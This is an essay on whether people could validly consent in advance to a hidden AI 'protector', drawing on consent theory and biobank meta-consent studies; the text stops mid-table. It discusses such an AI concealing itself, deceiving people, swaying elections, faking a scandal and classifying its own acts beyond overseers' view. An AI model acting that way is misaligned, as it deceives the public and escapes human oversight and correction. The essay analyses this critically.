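# Advance Consent to a Hidden Protector: Meta-Consent, Precommitment and Later Generations

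## What it would mean to authorize a hidden protector

A hidden protector is a powerful agent, usually a superintelligent AI, that guards a society while concealing that it exists. The idea is best known from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve ways that humanity's future with AI might go. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes one of them, "Protector God", as a future in which a nearly omniscient and omnipotent AI maximizes human happiness. The AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists.

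In "Benevolent Dictator", another of the twelve scenarios, an AI also runs society, under strict rules, but everybody knows this and can form an opinion about it, and most people approve. People living under the Protector God cannot complain about it or vote on it, because they do not know whether it exists, and the scenario does not require that anyone asked for their consent beforehand.

A society could seemingly fill that last gap if its members decided, openly and in advance, that they wanted such a guardian and agreed to remain uninformed later. Whether this would count as authorizing the protector depends on what consent does and what it requires.

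### What consent does

When a person consents to an act that would otherwise wrong them, the act becomes permissible. Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* gives the example of someone who is desperate to catch a flight and asks to borrow your car. That person has a duty to you not to take it, and your agreement removes the duty. Taking the car might still be wrong on balance, say because the trip is unimportant and your family badly needs the car that week, but it would no longer violate your right.

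Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, define valid consent to something as an act by which a person waives her right against that thing. The waiver is narrow. A patient who consents to her doctor drawing blood has not consented to anyone else putting a needle in her arm, or to the doctor hugging her.

A hidden protector would need many waivers, because it would presumably watch people all the time, alter the results of their choices, and mislead them about why events turned out as they did. Its good intentions would not make these waivers unnecessary. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention on a competent adult who has not agreed to it is impermissible, even when her physicians recommend it and it is meant to help her.

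That rule has an exception for severe danger to third parties, and a defender of the protector could invoke it, since the protector's job is to avert disasters. The same entry points out that nobody thinks a government needs every citizen's consent before it changes traffic regulations, although such changes can affect accident rates on a large scale. Perhaps, then, protection on this scale needs no consent either. But traffic rules are public, so drivers who dislike them can find out who made them and campaign for different ones. This serves much of the purpose that individual consent serves in a clinic. Concealment removes that substitute, so a hidden protector raises the question of consent even though a speed limit does not.

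### When consent is valid

Bioethicists usually name three conditions for valid consent: the person must be competent to decide, must decide voluntarily, and must have adequate information.

Competence raises no special puzzle here, except that it excludes children, who would live under the protector like everyone else.

It is harder to judge whether the consent would be voluntary. Most philosophers define coercion as getting someone's agreement by threatening her with a serious loss, measured against what she has now or ought to have. A society that fears extinction and sees a protector as its only way out is not coerced by that fact alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar case of a very sick patient who will die unless she takes an unpleasant drug, and says it would be absurd to refuse her the drug on the ground that she had no real choice. The society's case would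 be different if the would-be protector had caused the danger or steered the vote. An agent able to hide inside a society for decades could probably steer a vote without anyone noticing, so the safest time to hold the vote is before any such agent exists.

Millum and Bromwich defend a minimal standard for what a person must understand to give valid consent. She must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to, but she does not need to know every risk. They imagine a cancer patient, Miguel, who joins a trial of an experimental injection. If the injection has dangers that no scientist has yet thought of, and his doctor tells him that there may be unknown risks, his consent is valid. If the doctor knows of a danger and doesn't tell him, his consent is invalid, although he may be no more ignorant than in the first case. On their account, this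 is because the doctor gains control over his decision by withholding something she has reason to think he would want to know. Voters could likewise authorize a protector without foreseeing everything it would do, but not if its designers had withheld a known flaw.

A. John Simmons's *Forms and conditions* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) adds two conditions. The person must intend to consent, and so to change the moral relations between the parties. What the person consents to must also be acceptable. Most legal systems, for example, refuse to enforce an agreement to become a slave, however freely someone signed it. A critic could argue that permanent, undetectable supervision is unacceptable too. The comparison with slavery is not obviously right, since a slave knows he has a master and suffers for it. But the happiness of the supervised people is not enough to dismiss it, because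 a slave's contract would be void even if he were contented.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

Actual consent is consent that someone really gave. It can be express, as with a signature or a raised hand, or tacit, when silence or inaction signals consent in the right setting. In Simmons's standard example, a company chairman announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether there are any objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have tacitly consented.

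Silence counts as consent only under certain conditions. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of a 1976 paper by Simmons, lists five. It must be clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person must be aware of this. There must be a reasonable period for objecting, with a clear end. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and it must not harm the objector too much.

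People living under a hidden protector do not meet the awareness condition, so their failure to object is not evidence of consent. Some philosophers think Simmons asks too much. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, describes a sign at a port terminal in Barbados which warned that anyone entering was deemed to consent to a search. Puryear argues that a traveller who reads the sign and walks in has consented, even if the traveller only wanted to get into town. Actual knowledge may not be necessary either, so long as one could reasonably have expected the person to know. But without the sign or any other way of knowing, the traveller would not have consented. Even this account, which is about as permissive as accounts of tacit consent get, excludes the hidden protector, because people have no way of knowing about a protector that hides successfully.

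Hypothetical consent is consent that people have not given but would give under stated conditions. Anyone defending a protector that never asked for consent would naturally appeal to it, arguing that people would have agreed if they had understood the danger. The classic reply comes from Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that rational people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker form of an actual one.

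Suppose, he writes, that two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in. The other refuses because he is about to win. The second player might well have accepted a rule about short decks before the game, but he never did, so no agreement binds him. Saying that he would have agreed is a way of saying that throwing the hand in is fair and sensible. That argument doesn't depend on the hypothetical agreement, so if the player can answer it, the agreement gives him no further reason to throw the hand in.

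Dworkin's other example fits the hidden protector even more closely because time passes in it. On Monday I do not know what my painting is worth and would sell it to you for $100. On Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. A court could not fairly force me to sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday because I would have agreed to on Monday. People frightened by the arrival of superintelligence might likewise have accepted a hidden protector if asked, based on what they knew then. Later, when they know more and the world is safer, they may have reason to be glad that nobody asked.

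Dworkin holds that when people have actually contracted to settle their disputes in a certain way, the contract itself is a strong reason to hold them to it, separate from their reasons for signing, even if some misjudged their own interest. A vote would therefore give the protector's defender a second argument. Besides arguing that the arrangement is good, which is all that's possible without a vote, the defender could tell dissenters who took part that they had agreed to it.

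Hypothetical consent sometimes carries weight. Dworkin allows that a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may rely on the fact that he would accept a transfusion. The man is disposed to accept it at the time of treatment, and he loses nothing by not being consulted. The protector's public, however, is conscious and can be consulted. Someone might object that asking people would ruin what the protector offers, since they would lose the feeling of running their own lives. That may be a reason not to ask them while the protector is at work, but it doesn't count against asking them earlier.

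Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, thinks that critics have applied Dworkin's objection too broadly. Hardly anyone believes that our duty not to harm people depends on our having consented to it, so a hypothetical contract is no defect in a theory of basic morality. The objection has force where consent seems to matter, as with rules that a state enforces. Covert rule by a superior agent seems to be such a case.

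Stark also separates hypothetical consent from actual consent about hypothetical circumstances, and an advance vote for a protector would be the second kind. If I agree today to drive a friend to the airport if her car is still in the shop, I have actually consented, even though she may never need the ride. In the same way, a society could actually consent today to secret protection if a certain danger arises.

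### The difficulty

To authorize something, people have to know that they are doing so. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, distinguish authorizing a proposal from merely yielding to it or complying with it, and they require the person to understand that they are authorizing it. Many doctors have missed the distinction. In a 1982 survey of American physicians that they cite, only 26 percent connected informed consent with the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment. A government would make the same mistake if it published its plan for a protector and treated the lack of protest as authorization. But the protector has to remain unknown, so the people it guards cannot know about the thing they are supposed to have authorized.

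People can authorize a hidden protector without contradiction, because they can know about it when they vote and be ignorant of it later. If the voters know that the protector is now running, it is not fully hidden, even if its operations are secret. They might instead approve a protector that may or may not ever exist, and agree not to be told which. That would leave them roughly where Tegmark's doubting humans are. Complete concealment would seem to require that people forget the vote, or die and leave descendants who never hear of it, and then the people being protected cannot remember agreeing. Hiding the protector more fully means that the public knows less about what it has set up, which makes it harder to say that the public authorized this particular protector.

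An early, knowing agreement might make later, unknowing consent possible. Edward suggests something like this in *Unintentional Consent*. He changes the boardroom example so that one member daydreams through the chairman's announcement, and he argues that her silence may still bind her. The members might even have accepted, on joining, that silence after a clear proposal counts as consent whatever they intended. For Edward, the daydreamer is bound because she is responsible for not listening. Nobody under a hidden protector is responsible for failing to notice it, so their silence cannot bind them as hers does, and only the original agreement could authorize the protector.

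Medicine has a smaller version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises but does not settle the case of a patient who asks her physician to lie to her if her prognosis turns out to be hopeless. Waivers seem easiest to accept when the patient can cancel them, as when she asks to be spared the details unless she requests them. But a person who does not know the protector exists does not know there is anything to cancel. How serious this is depends on whether we compare authorizing the protector to consenting to invasive treatment, which a patient can withdraw by changing her mind, or to casting a vote, which cannot be taken back.

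### The parts of an authorization

A working authorization would need at least these parts:

- A consenting act, which people perform at some definite time and understand to be an authorization.
- A scope: what the protector may do, what it may conceal, and from whom. It is easy to approve "protection" and much harder to say which lies that includes.
- A trigger, like the friend's car still being in the shop. Somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met, and the public, by design, will not be in a position to.
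- A way to check the protector and to withdraw the permission. If the public cannot do this, others would have to do it on its behalf.
- A set of people bound. Simmons's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy is severe on this point: majorities seem to have authority over us only because we personally consented to it earlier, and our forebears could not have been authorized to consent for us at all.

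Existing medical practices include some of these parts, but in each practice the person who agrees already knows what kind of institution will act on the agreement.

A biobank stores blood, tissue and health data for research, and its donors often agree to studies that nobody has designed yet. Since 2018, United States regulations have let people who donate blood in a medical trial authorize its use in any future trial. Under a further proposal, called meta-consent, donors would choose in advance how and when researchers must ask them again.

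In a Ulysses contract, the signer instructs others to override the signer's later refusal. The name comes from the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Psychiatric patients with episodic illness use these contracts, also called self-binding directives, to arrange treatment that they expect to reject once they are unwell.

In an advance directive, a person states how they should be treated once they can no longer decide. By then, the person may not know that doctors are acting on it, or remember writing it.

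## Meta-consent: choosing in advance how to be asked

A biobank may keep a donor's blood sample for decades and supply it to researchers who are still at school when she gives it. The philosopher Neil Manson explains in *The biobank consent debate* (2018) that a person giving informed consent to research ordinarily has to learn who the researchers are, what the study is for and what risks it carries. The bank has none of this information when it takes the sample. It could ask her later, but donors become harder to find every year.

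People voting on a hidden protector would face the same gap, since they would be permitting responses to dangers nobody can describe yet. Biobanks have tried several ways of asking for permission under these conditions, and researchers have studied how donors respond.

### Ways of asking

Suppose that ten years after the donation, a drug company wants to use the sample in a study of heart disease.

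Under specific consent, the bank has to describe each study to the donor in writing and wait for her answer. She controls each use, but the bank has to repeat this for every study and every donor, and many people will not agree. In *Meta consent* (2015), the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm cite research in which 50 to 90 percent of participants agreed to further use of their tissue, and 40 to 90 percent to further use of their health data. They also worry that people who receive many requests will start answering out of habit.

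Under broad consent, the donor agreed at the start to a described range of research, such as medical studies that an ethics committee approves. The committee decides whether the heart study falls within that range, and nobody contacts her. In *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis*, Neamțu, Barna and colleagues (2026) describe broad consent as the internationally endorsed default for research biobanks, but add that it can quickly lose legitimacy when later uses depart from what donors had in mind. Their example is the controversy of 2024 and 2025 over UK Biobank data reaching embryo-screening research and research close to the insurance business.

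Under blanket consent, the donor agreed to all research, so the company can get her sample without anyone checking its study against a description she approved. Philosophers disagree about whether consent this open can be informed.

Dynamic consent is specific consent given through an online account. The donor gets a message about the heart study and can accept or decline, and she can change her standing preferences whenever she likes. Neamțu and colleagues report that dynamic consent has mostly remained at pilot scale. It excludes people without good internet access, and those who have it can tire of the requests.

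### How meta-consent works

Ploug and Holm propose letting each person choose among these methods and make different choices for different kinds of research. They call this meta-consent because the choice is about future requests for consent.

The health authorities act first. They decide whether there is any research for which nobody needs to ask, perhaps because it uses only a limited set of anonymous data. Each person then fills in an online table for everything else. Some rows are types of data, such as patient records or tissue and genomic data. Others are settings in which research takes place, such as public or private, commercial or non-commercial, national or international. For every row she ticks dynamic consent, broad consent, blanket consent or blanket refusal. (In later work Ploug and Holm list specific consent instead of dynamic consent, but the tick means the same thing: ask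 me every time.)

When a study falls under several rows, the strictest choice applies. If the donor ticked blanket consent for patient records but chose to be asked before any commercial research, the drug company has to ask her before it reads her records.

People would make these choices when they reach legal adulthood. Ploug and Holm suggest making this mandatory and placing it alongside the other democratic rights that young people acquire at that age. Parents would choose for younger children. If someone never fills in the table, doctors could remind her when she comes for treatment, official websites could remind her when she logs in, or broad consent could be the default. She can change her choices at any time, and the system should prompt her regularly to review them.

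Of the four options, ticking blanket consent permits the research in advance, while ticking specific consent permits nothing yet and only tells researchers that the person wants to hear about each project. Manson finds "meta-consent" a misleading name for the whole menu, and in *The ethics of biobanking* (2019) he prefers "consent à la carte". *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* (2021) records the criticism that meta-consent leaves later uses as unknowable as before. A person who minds this can choose to be asked each time, but that works only if somebody is able to send the request.

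### What people choose

In May 2016 Ploug and Holm tried the menu out as a smartphone app. They describe the results in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (2017). Through a polling company they invited 1,000 Danish adults, a sample representative of the population by sex, age and region, and 221 completed the app. Of the rest, 188 had no smartphone or tablet and 407 did not want to take part. Some of the choices were:

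| Type of data or research | Blanket refusal | Specific consent | Broad consent | Blanket consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic patient record | 0.5% | 40.7% | 17.6% | 41.2% |
| Public research | 1.4% | 29.9% | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| Private non-commercial research | 1.8% | 51.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Private commercial research | 4.1% | 62.0% | 18.6% | 15.4% |
| International research | 3.2% | 54.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |

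On patient records, the respondents split almost evenly between those who never wanted to be asked again and those who wanted a request every time. No single rule would suit both groups, which is Ploug and Holm's main argument for a menu of consent options. The respondents also seem to have cared more about who would use the data than about the kind of data. The share choosing blanket consent ranged from 34 to 46 percent across types of data, but from 15 to 45 percent across types of research.

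The response rate was low, at 22 percent, and the respondents were somewhat better educated than Danes in general. More than three quarters said the choices were easy to understand, but Ploug and Holm say future work should measure understanding objectively. Half of the respondents finished in less than four and a half minutes, the fastest in 48 seconds. Respondents also knew that their choices would have no effect. The study is good evidence that people differ about how they want to be asked, but much weaker evidence that they understood what they were choosing.

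Cumyn, Barton and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data*, examined more closely whether people understand meta-consent. They held eight focus groups in Quebec with 63 people, and recruited half of the groups from people who had not finished high school. After watching and discussing two short videos, participants chose a type of consent for each of 16 categories of research. The categories combined four yes-or-no features, namely whether the data carried direct identifiers, included genetic information, would be used by a private company, or would leave Canada. The researchers judged that participants of every age and education level had grasped the main ideas and could explain their choices. For the least sensitive category (no direct identifiers, no genetic information, public or academic users, only in Canada), 87 percent gave broad approval.

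Almost all participants also accepted that, for this mildest category, the authorities could make approval a default that nobody could change. But many cared more about knowing who was using their data, and why, than about the consent process. One man said he wanted this information because of what somebody might be able to do with the data in ten or fifteen years. A government could ask such people to consent to a hidden protector, but it could not later give them the information they valued more.

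Neither study involved real choices, but *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,212 participants in a national genetic screening project in Australia whose answers governed later use of their samples. They could give broad consent or answer ten more detailed questions, mostly about who might use their samples and for what. This was not quite meta-consent, but it shows how many people use a menu of choices when they have one. Only 23.5 percent answered the detailed questions, and the rest gave broad consent. Among people using the project's website who made no detailed choices, 91 percent never opened the page with the questions. In two small groups whose enrolment led them through that page, 87 and 100 percent answered.

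Of those who did answer, 78 percent would share with universities, 59 percent with governments and 34 percent with companies, and 57.5 percent wanted a notice every time anyone shared their information. Only 6.7 percent of the website users who had made choices changed any of them, and three fifths of all the changes came within an hour of the first answer. Later changes tended to follow a prompt, such as a test result or an email warning that the website would soon close. In the week after news broke of a large data breach at an Australian insurer, only one person changed their answers. People evidently seldom use a right to revise unless something reminds them of it, and a hidden protector would try not to remind them.

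The largest new scheme offers much less choice than the Danish app. The European Health Data Space, a European Union regulation in force since March 2025, will let researchers apply for permits to use health records and biobank data without asking for consent. According to Neamțu and colleagues, the permit provision takes effect in March 2029, and in March 2031 for genomic data. Individuals can opt out, and member states may add stricter rules for sensitive data such as genetic information.

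### Manson's objections

Manson accepts that a biobank may offer meta-consent, but he denies that it owes donors this option, partly because of the cost.

Manson argues that donors' wanting a choice of consent types does not oblige the bank to provide one, just as wanting a free laptop would not oblige it to buy them one. People also disagree about taxes, but nobody would settle that by letting each person choose her own tax system. A consent system has to balance the interests of donors against those of everyone who benefits from research, and money the bank spends on administration cannot go to research. Even if most donors choose broad consent, the bank must be ready to send specific requests to all of them, since any donor may switch. If 30,000 people have asked for specific consent, researchers have to wait for all of them to respond. Manson admits that he has no precise costings, but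 thinks a system with more choices is likely to cost more.

In a reply also called *The biobank consent debate* (2019), Ploug and Holm called Manson's account of the costs incomplete and therefore misleading. Manson answered in *The case against meta-consent* (2020) that they had not answered his argument and had even strengthened it. In *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* (2020), Ploug and Holm responded that broad consent goes out of date as research changes. They argued that their preferred version of meta-consent, a single national platform, solves this problem and avoids his objections about cost and burden. They had pointed out in 2015 that Denmark and Norway already give each resident an identification code and an official electronic mailbox, so most of the infrastructure exists.

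A national platform would spare each biobank the expense of building its own system, but it would not make 30,000 people answer any sooner. Researchers who would have to use such systems still have concerns about them. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* (2025), an interdisciplinary group on brain organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells) declined to recommend dynamic consent widely. The group expected researchers to avoid cell lines whose donors could change the terms. For a protector, the price of a consent platform would hardly matter, but the delay might, since a new virus can spread a long way while millions of people decide.

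Manson's other objection is to the idea that people have a right to design their own consent. They can set conditions on it, but nobody else has to accept those conditions. Suppose you ask to borrow my camera for a long holiday, and I agree on condition that you contact me before using it in the rain. You wrong me if you take the camera and ignore the condition, but not if you dislike my terms and borrow a camera from someone else. You may also tell me at the outset that you will be out of reach, and I can then refuse to lend it. In the same way, donors can refuse to give broad consent, but a biobank that offers no other kind wrongs nobody, provided that broad consent is ethically adequate and the bank is truthful and puts no pressure on anyone.

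Ploug and Holm argued that if we want to protect autonomy, we should also protect people's wish to consent in a particular way. Manson answers that researchers must inform donors because the research would otherwise violate their rights, and that this does not create a general duty to promote autonomy. A donor might decide better if she were not worrying about her leaking roof, but the biobank does not have to mend it. In their 2019 reply, Ploug and Holm say that Manson's defence of broad consent rests on an analogy that misrepresents how biobank research is conducted, and that meta-consent fits this research better and enables autonomous choice. The last point does not answer his objection, because he can agree that a menu of consent options enables autonomous choice and still deny that the biobank has to provide one.

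However, Manson's argument depends on people being able to refuse a deal. The owner of the camera can keep it, and the biobank can find another donor. Manson also limits his argument to biobanks and leaves aside other uses of medical data. Even if he is right about biobanks, people living under a protector might have a claim to help set its terms, because they cannot refuse those terms and still live in the society it guards.

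### A consent form for a hidden protector

Imagine that a country is considering a protector and gives every adult a form modelled on Ploug and Holm's. The voters know that engineers may later switch the protector on and that nobody will tell them if this happens. One voter, Ingrid, fills in her preferences without thinking about concealment.

| What the protector might do | Ingrid's choice | Could a hidden protector respect it? |
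|---|---|---|
| Prevent a pandemic | Blanket consent | Yes, because it never has to ask |
| Stop a war | Broad consent: it may disable weapons and block orders, but must ask before doing anything else | Only if it treats "anything else" as forbidden |
| Read her private messages | Specific consent: ask every time | Only by never reading them |
| Influence an election | Blanket refusal | Yes, but she could not check |

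Ingrid's choice about private messages fails at the first request, because a protector that asks to read them reveals that it exists and is interested in her. Sending the request through a government office would not help if the office only writes to people when a protector wants something. Suppose Ingrid thinks there is a one in ten chance that the protector is running. If a request is nine times as likely to arrive when there is a protector as when there is not, receiving one should raise her estimate to one in two. Her estimate should stay at one in ten only if a request is equally likely with or without a protector.

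The office could try to arrange this by sending out invented requests, so that a real one would not stand out. But specific consent is consent to one act that somebody has truthfully described. The office would be deceiving people to get their permission, and they would soon learn to answer without thinking, as Ploug and Holm fear overburdened donors will. The details that make a truthful request worth reading would also often let people confirm that it was real. Concealment therefore rules out both specific consent and dynamic consent, which adds still more messages. A protector that took Ingrid's tick seriously would have to treat it as a refusal.

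Broad consent works until the protector needs to do something it doesn't cover. Suppose the protector has disabled the weapons and blocked the orders, and the only remaining way to prevent an invasion is to drive a minister from office. A biobank that uses broad consent promises to ask donors about anything outside the description on its form. The protector cannot keep that promise without revealing itself, so it must either let the invasion happen or go beyond what Ingrid allowed. To be usable, broad consent would have to become a closed list, with everything not on it refused. The people who write the list would then have to anticipate much more than a biobank does, because a biobank can write to the donor later about hard cases.

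Blanket consent for pandemics needs no request, and many voters might be willing to give it. European law already makes a partial exception for such cases. According to slides published by UODO, the Polish data protection authority, a public body may use the health data of people who have opted out if it needs the data for a purpose such as an emerging health threat and cannot get them in time by other means. The exception must also be in national law, so people can find out that it exists and which kind of body may use it. Ingrid's consent to the protector would have neither of these safeguards. Unlike a biobank, which can leave one person's sample unused, a protector cannot stop a pandemic only for the people who consented, so the country would have to turn millions of different forms into one decision.

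Ingrid's refusal on elections is compatible with secrecy, but it may be hard to apply. If a candidate who has promised to invade a neighbouring country is ahead in the polls, the protector could make sure he loses, which would both stop a war and influence an election. Ploug and Holm's rule applies the strictest choice, so the protector must leave the election alone. But somebody has to notice that the act falls under both headings. An ethics committee can do this at a biobank, whereas a hidden protector would classify its own acts. If it recorded this one only under "stopping a war", Ingrid would never find out.

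People can be asked to revise their choices without exposing the protector, as long as the requests go out on a fixed schedule. An election office could send everyone the form each January, whether or not a protector had ever existed, so nobody could tell from the letters whether one was running. Judging by the Australian results, the letters would also prompt changes that people would not make unprompted. The protector could read the new answers without acknowledging them. But the office would have to keep sending the form in quiet years as well as dangerous ones, and to everyone who came of age, so everyone who grew up in that country would learn that there might be a protector.

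## How much a valid consent can leave unspecified

Ingrid could mark on her form what a protector might do. Nobody told her who would build it, what it would value, or whether anyone would ever switch it on. Her mandate amounts to a sentence with gaps in it: "We permit ___ to do ___, starting ___." A ballot on a hidden protector could leave any of these blank:

- Who the protector is. Voters might know its design and its aims in detail, or only that "a capable AI" will do the work.
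- What it may do. They might approve a list of acts, or simply "protection".
- Whether and when it will exist. The danger that would justify it may never arise, and if it does, nobody will announce that the protector has started.

People leave each of these blank in ordinary life. A patient agrees to have her appendix out on Thursday without knowing which surgeon will operate. A man signs a cheque to his plumber but leaves the amount blank. A woman gives her brother power of attorney in case she becomes too ill to manage her affairs, without knowing whether he will ever have to use it. Supporters of a hidden protector might want to leave all three blank at once.

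### Letting someone else decide

Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, defend open-ended consent to biobank research by pointing out that people constantly let others decide for them without losing their autonomy. For example, you might ask a friend to order for you at a restaurant. You don't know what you will eat, but you can still be well informed if you know how your friend will decide, including what values she will apply, what she will be aiming at and whether she likes to surprise people. You would need to know what is in each dish only if you were choosing for yourself.

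On this view, a biobank donor also delegates. She agrees to let a particular body decide about her sample under particular rules. Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord (2015) state this idea in their title, *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance*. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes this as a move from controlling each use to trusting a group, and adds that the donor must both receive information and deliberate about joining.

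In *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues explain why a donor may most need facts about governance. Once she has given blood, she faces little physical risk. The remaining risks are that somebody leaks her data or that researchers use her sample in a way that offends her values, and both depend more on the bank's policies than on any single study. She may therefore learn more about her risks from the bank's rules than from a description of a heart study.

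Voters cannot know what a protector would do in a crisis sixty years from now. But they could know how it makes decisions, and by the restaurant argument their consent could then be valid even if it left much of what the protector may do unspecified. Sheehan and colleagues also mention marriage, in which people commit themselves to an uncertain future. People who marry, though, commit to a particular person.

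Letting a friend order for you at a restaurant is an easy case partly because you see what you get. If the friend orders tripe, you can order for yourself next time. Biobanks need a substitute for this check. Sheehan and colleagues want open, independent governing bodies that include patients and members of the public, and they want researchers to keep participants informed as the research develops. Mikkelsen and colleagues defend broad consent only if the biobank adds strong ethical review and continuous communication. A hidden protector cannot communicate with the people it guards, so its defenders can use the idea of delegation from this literature but cannot meet the conditions that make delegation safe in biobanks.

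### The authority problem

Both meta-consent and dynamic consent let donors choose broad consent. Sheehan and colleagues take this as an admission that broad consent is acceptable, since nobody would deliberately offer donors an unethical option. Supporters of these models therefore have to explain on other grounds why donors, rather than researchers, should decide what choices donors get. Sheehan and colleagues call this the authority problem, and they think the answer depends on what an activity is for.

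Sandwich shop customers should design their own lunch, because they know best what they like and the shop depends on pleasing them. Airline passengers choose whether to board, but ordinarily cannot get off or change destination once the plane starts to taxi, because safe and efficient flying requires a fixed plan. Overseas aid volunteers choose whether to join, but the organizers decide what the programme involves and expect them to see it through. Sheehan and colleagues think medical research resembles the aid programme, because future patients would suffer if participants kept changing the terms. Researchers and their governing bodies should therefore set the terms, and participants should accept or decline them.

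Like a hidden protector, a flight cannot follow a different course for each person, and a passenger can sleep the whole way without her consent lapsing. But she knew the airline and the destination when she consented. If the crew took her to a different country for her own good, her ticket would not excuse them. The flight also ends within hours, and then she can see whether they took her where they promised.

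The volunteer knows much less about what is coming, and Sheehan and colleagues make some allowance for this. A volunteer who turns out to be the only foreign woman in a mostly male village might reasonably discuss changing her role or leaving. The organizers still decide, but she knows who they are and can tell them what has gone wrong, which nobody could do with a hidden protector.

The volunteer is held to her word because villagers depend on her, and this reason also applies only in part to a voter who wants to change the protector's terms. The voter may be putting her neighbours at risk, but like the villagers, she is one of the people the programme is meant to help, and they surely deserve a say in what counts as helping them.

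Experts may know far more than voters about how to stop a virus, so it makes sense to leave the methods to them or to the protector. But the experts have no such advantage in judging how much privacy a person should give up for safety, or whether a safer life is better than a more self-governed one. On those questions voters are more like the sandwich shop's customers. Sheehan and colleagues want researchers to consider participants' wishes, but mainly because this helps them design programmes that people will join. A protector's designers would have less reason to do so, because the protector would guard people whether or not they joined.

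### Consent under a description

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person consents to another's act under a certain description. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, thinks this sharply limits what consent can justify. Consent, like belief, is an attitude to a proposition. I can believe that I am talking to my new neighbour without believing that I am talking to a burglar, even if my neighbour is one. Similarly, I can consent to a genetic test without consenting to the bad news it may bring, if I have not understood what a positive result would mean. O'Neill concludes that people give informed and free consent to rather little, so appeals to consent can justify rather little.

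In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill applies this to Alder Hey, an English children's hospital where doctors had kept the organs of children who had died. Some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue but objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill holds that the parents were right as a point of logic, even though organs are made of tissue.

Suppose voters let a protector "prevent war", and the only way to prevent one turns out to be faking a scandal that ends a minister's career. If O'Neill is right, the voters have not consented to the faked scandal, even though it was necessary for something they did consent to.

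A defender could reply that the voters didn't need to consent to what the protector chose, because they had left the choice to it. A diner who asks her friend to order and gets tripe has not consented to tripe, but she has no complaint against her friend. The parents at Alder Hey, by contrast, had agreed to the removal of tissue but had not asked the hospital to decide what to take.

I think this reply works, but O'Neill's point then applies to the delegation itself. Telling a friend "order for me" does not let them order my meals for the rest of my life, or order something they know I would refuse. Voters who approve "protection" have to understand that they are letting something else choose for them, and that it may choose to lie to them.

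Fully specific consent is impossible, because anyone can always add more to a description, and O'Neill does not ask for it. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, also deny that more specific consent is always ethically better. O'Neill wants people to be able to get more information whenever they ask for it and to withdraw their consent easily. A hidden protector could offer neither, but before the vote its designers could publish their plans in layers, from a one-page summary to the full technical file, and each voter could read as much as she liked.

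In *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, Hofmann is less willing to accept open-ended consent. Hansson and colleagues defend broad consent on condition that biobanks handle information safely, let donors withdraw and submit new studies to an ethics board. Hofmann, replying to them, doubts these safeguards. People can withdraw only if they know they are enrolled, and many participants in a large Norwegian study of mothers and children probably do not. Ethics boards also make mistakes. A Norwegian committee approved a project that tested newborns for diabetes genes, and it emerged only after parents raised concerns that the research broke the country's rules on genetic testing.

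Hansson and colleagues also argue that forbidding broad consent would restrict people's autonomy. Hofmann answers that they have confused autonomy with liberty. A person may be free to waive all her protections without understanding or controlling what happens next. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* sets out the opposing argument that it is paternalistic to forbid a kind of consent some people find acceptable, because nobody has to take part in research. Like Manson's argument, this one depends on people being able to refuse.

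Hofmann objects to diluting consent because the word "consent" makes research look justified when donors have not understood enough to consent. Hansson and colleagues would allow researchers to use samples given for cancer research in other studies, because the donors never refused. Hofmann asks whether someone who agreed to give £900 from their bank account to cancer research could have £9,000 taken on the ground that they evidently approve of research. Hofmann would still let people "authorize" research they know little about, under conditions such as outside assessment and a right to withdraw. So calling the vote on a protector an authorization instead of a consent would satisfy Hofmann only if similar conditions came with it.

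Lay people also disagree about this. In *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, an interview study, one member of a patient organization said they lacked the information to make "a good, informed decision" under broad consent. But in *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, members of the public judged that a broad description of the research gave a donor enough information, although they rated a specific description somewhat higher.

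### What changes when people hear the details

Tomlinson, De Vries and colleagues tested how willing people remain to give open-ended consent once they learn what it might cover. They published the main results in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2015, and *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) describes the survey more fully. In June 2014 the researchers contacted 2,654 members of a panel representing the US population and analysed answers from 1,599 of them.

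The respondents read about an imaginary biobank that asked for "blanket consent". The name is slightly misleading, because a committee would check that each study was well designed, protected privacy and would help society. Respondents averaged 5.1 out of 6 on a quiz about the description. They then rated, on a six-point scale, whether they would donate for any research the bank allowed, without further consent. The researchers counted the upper three points as willing. Next they told respondents that some research might conflict with donors' beliefs. For each of seven possible uses, they asked whether respondents would still give blanket consent if scientists might use their samples that way.

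| Possible use | Willing to give blanket consent |
|---|---|
| None named | 68% |
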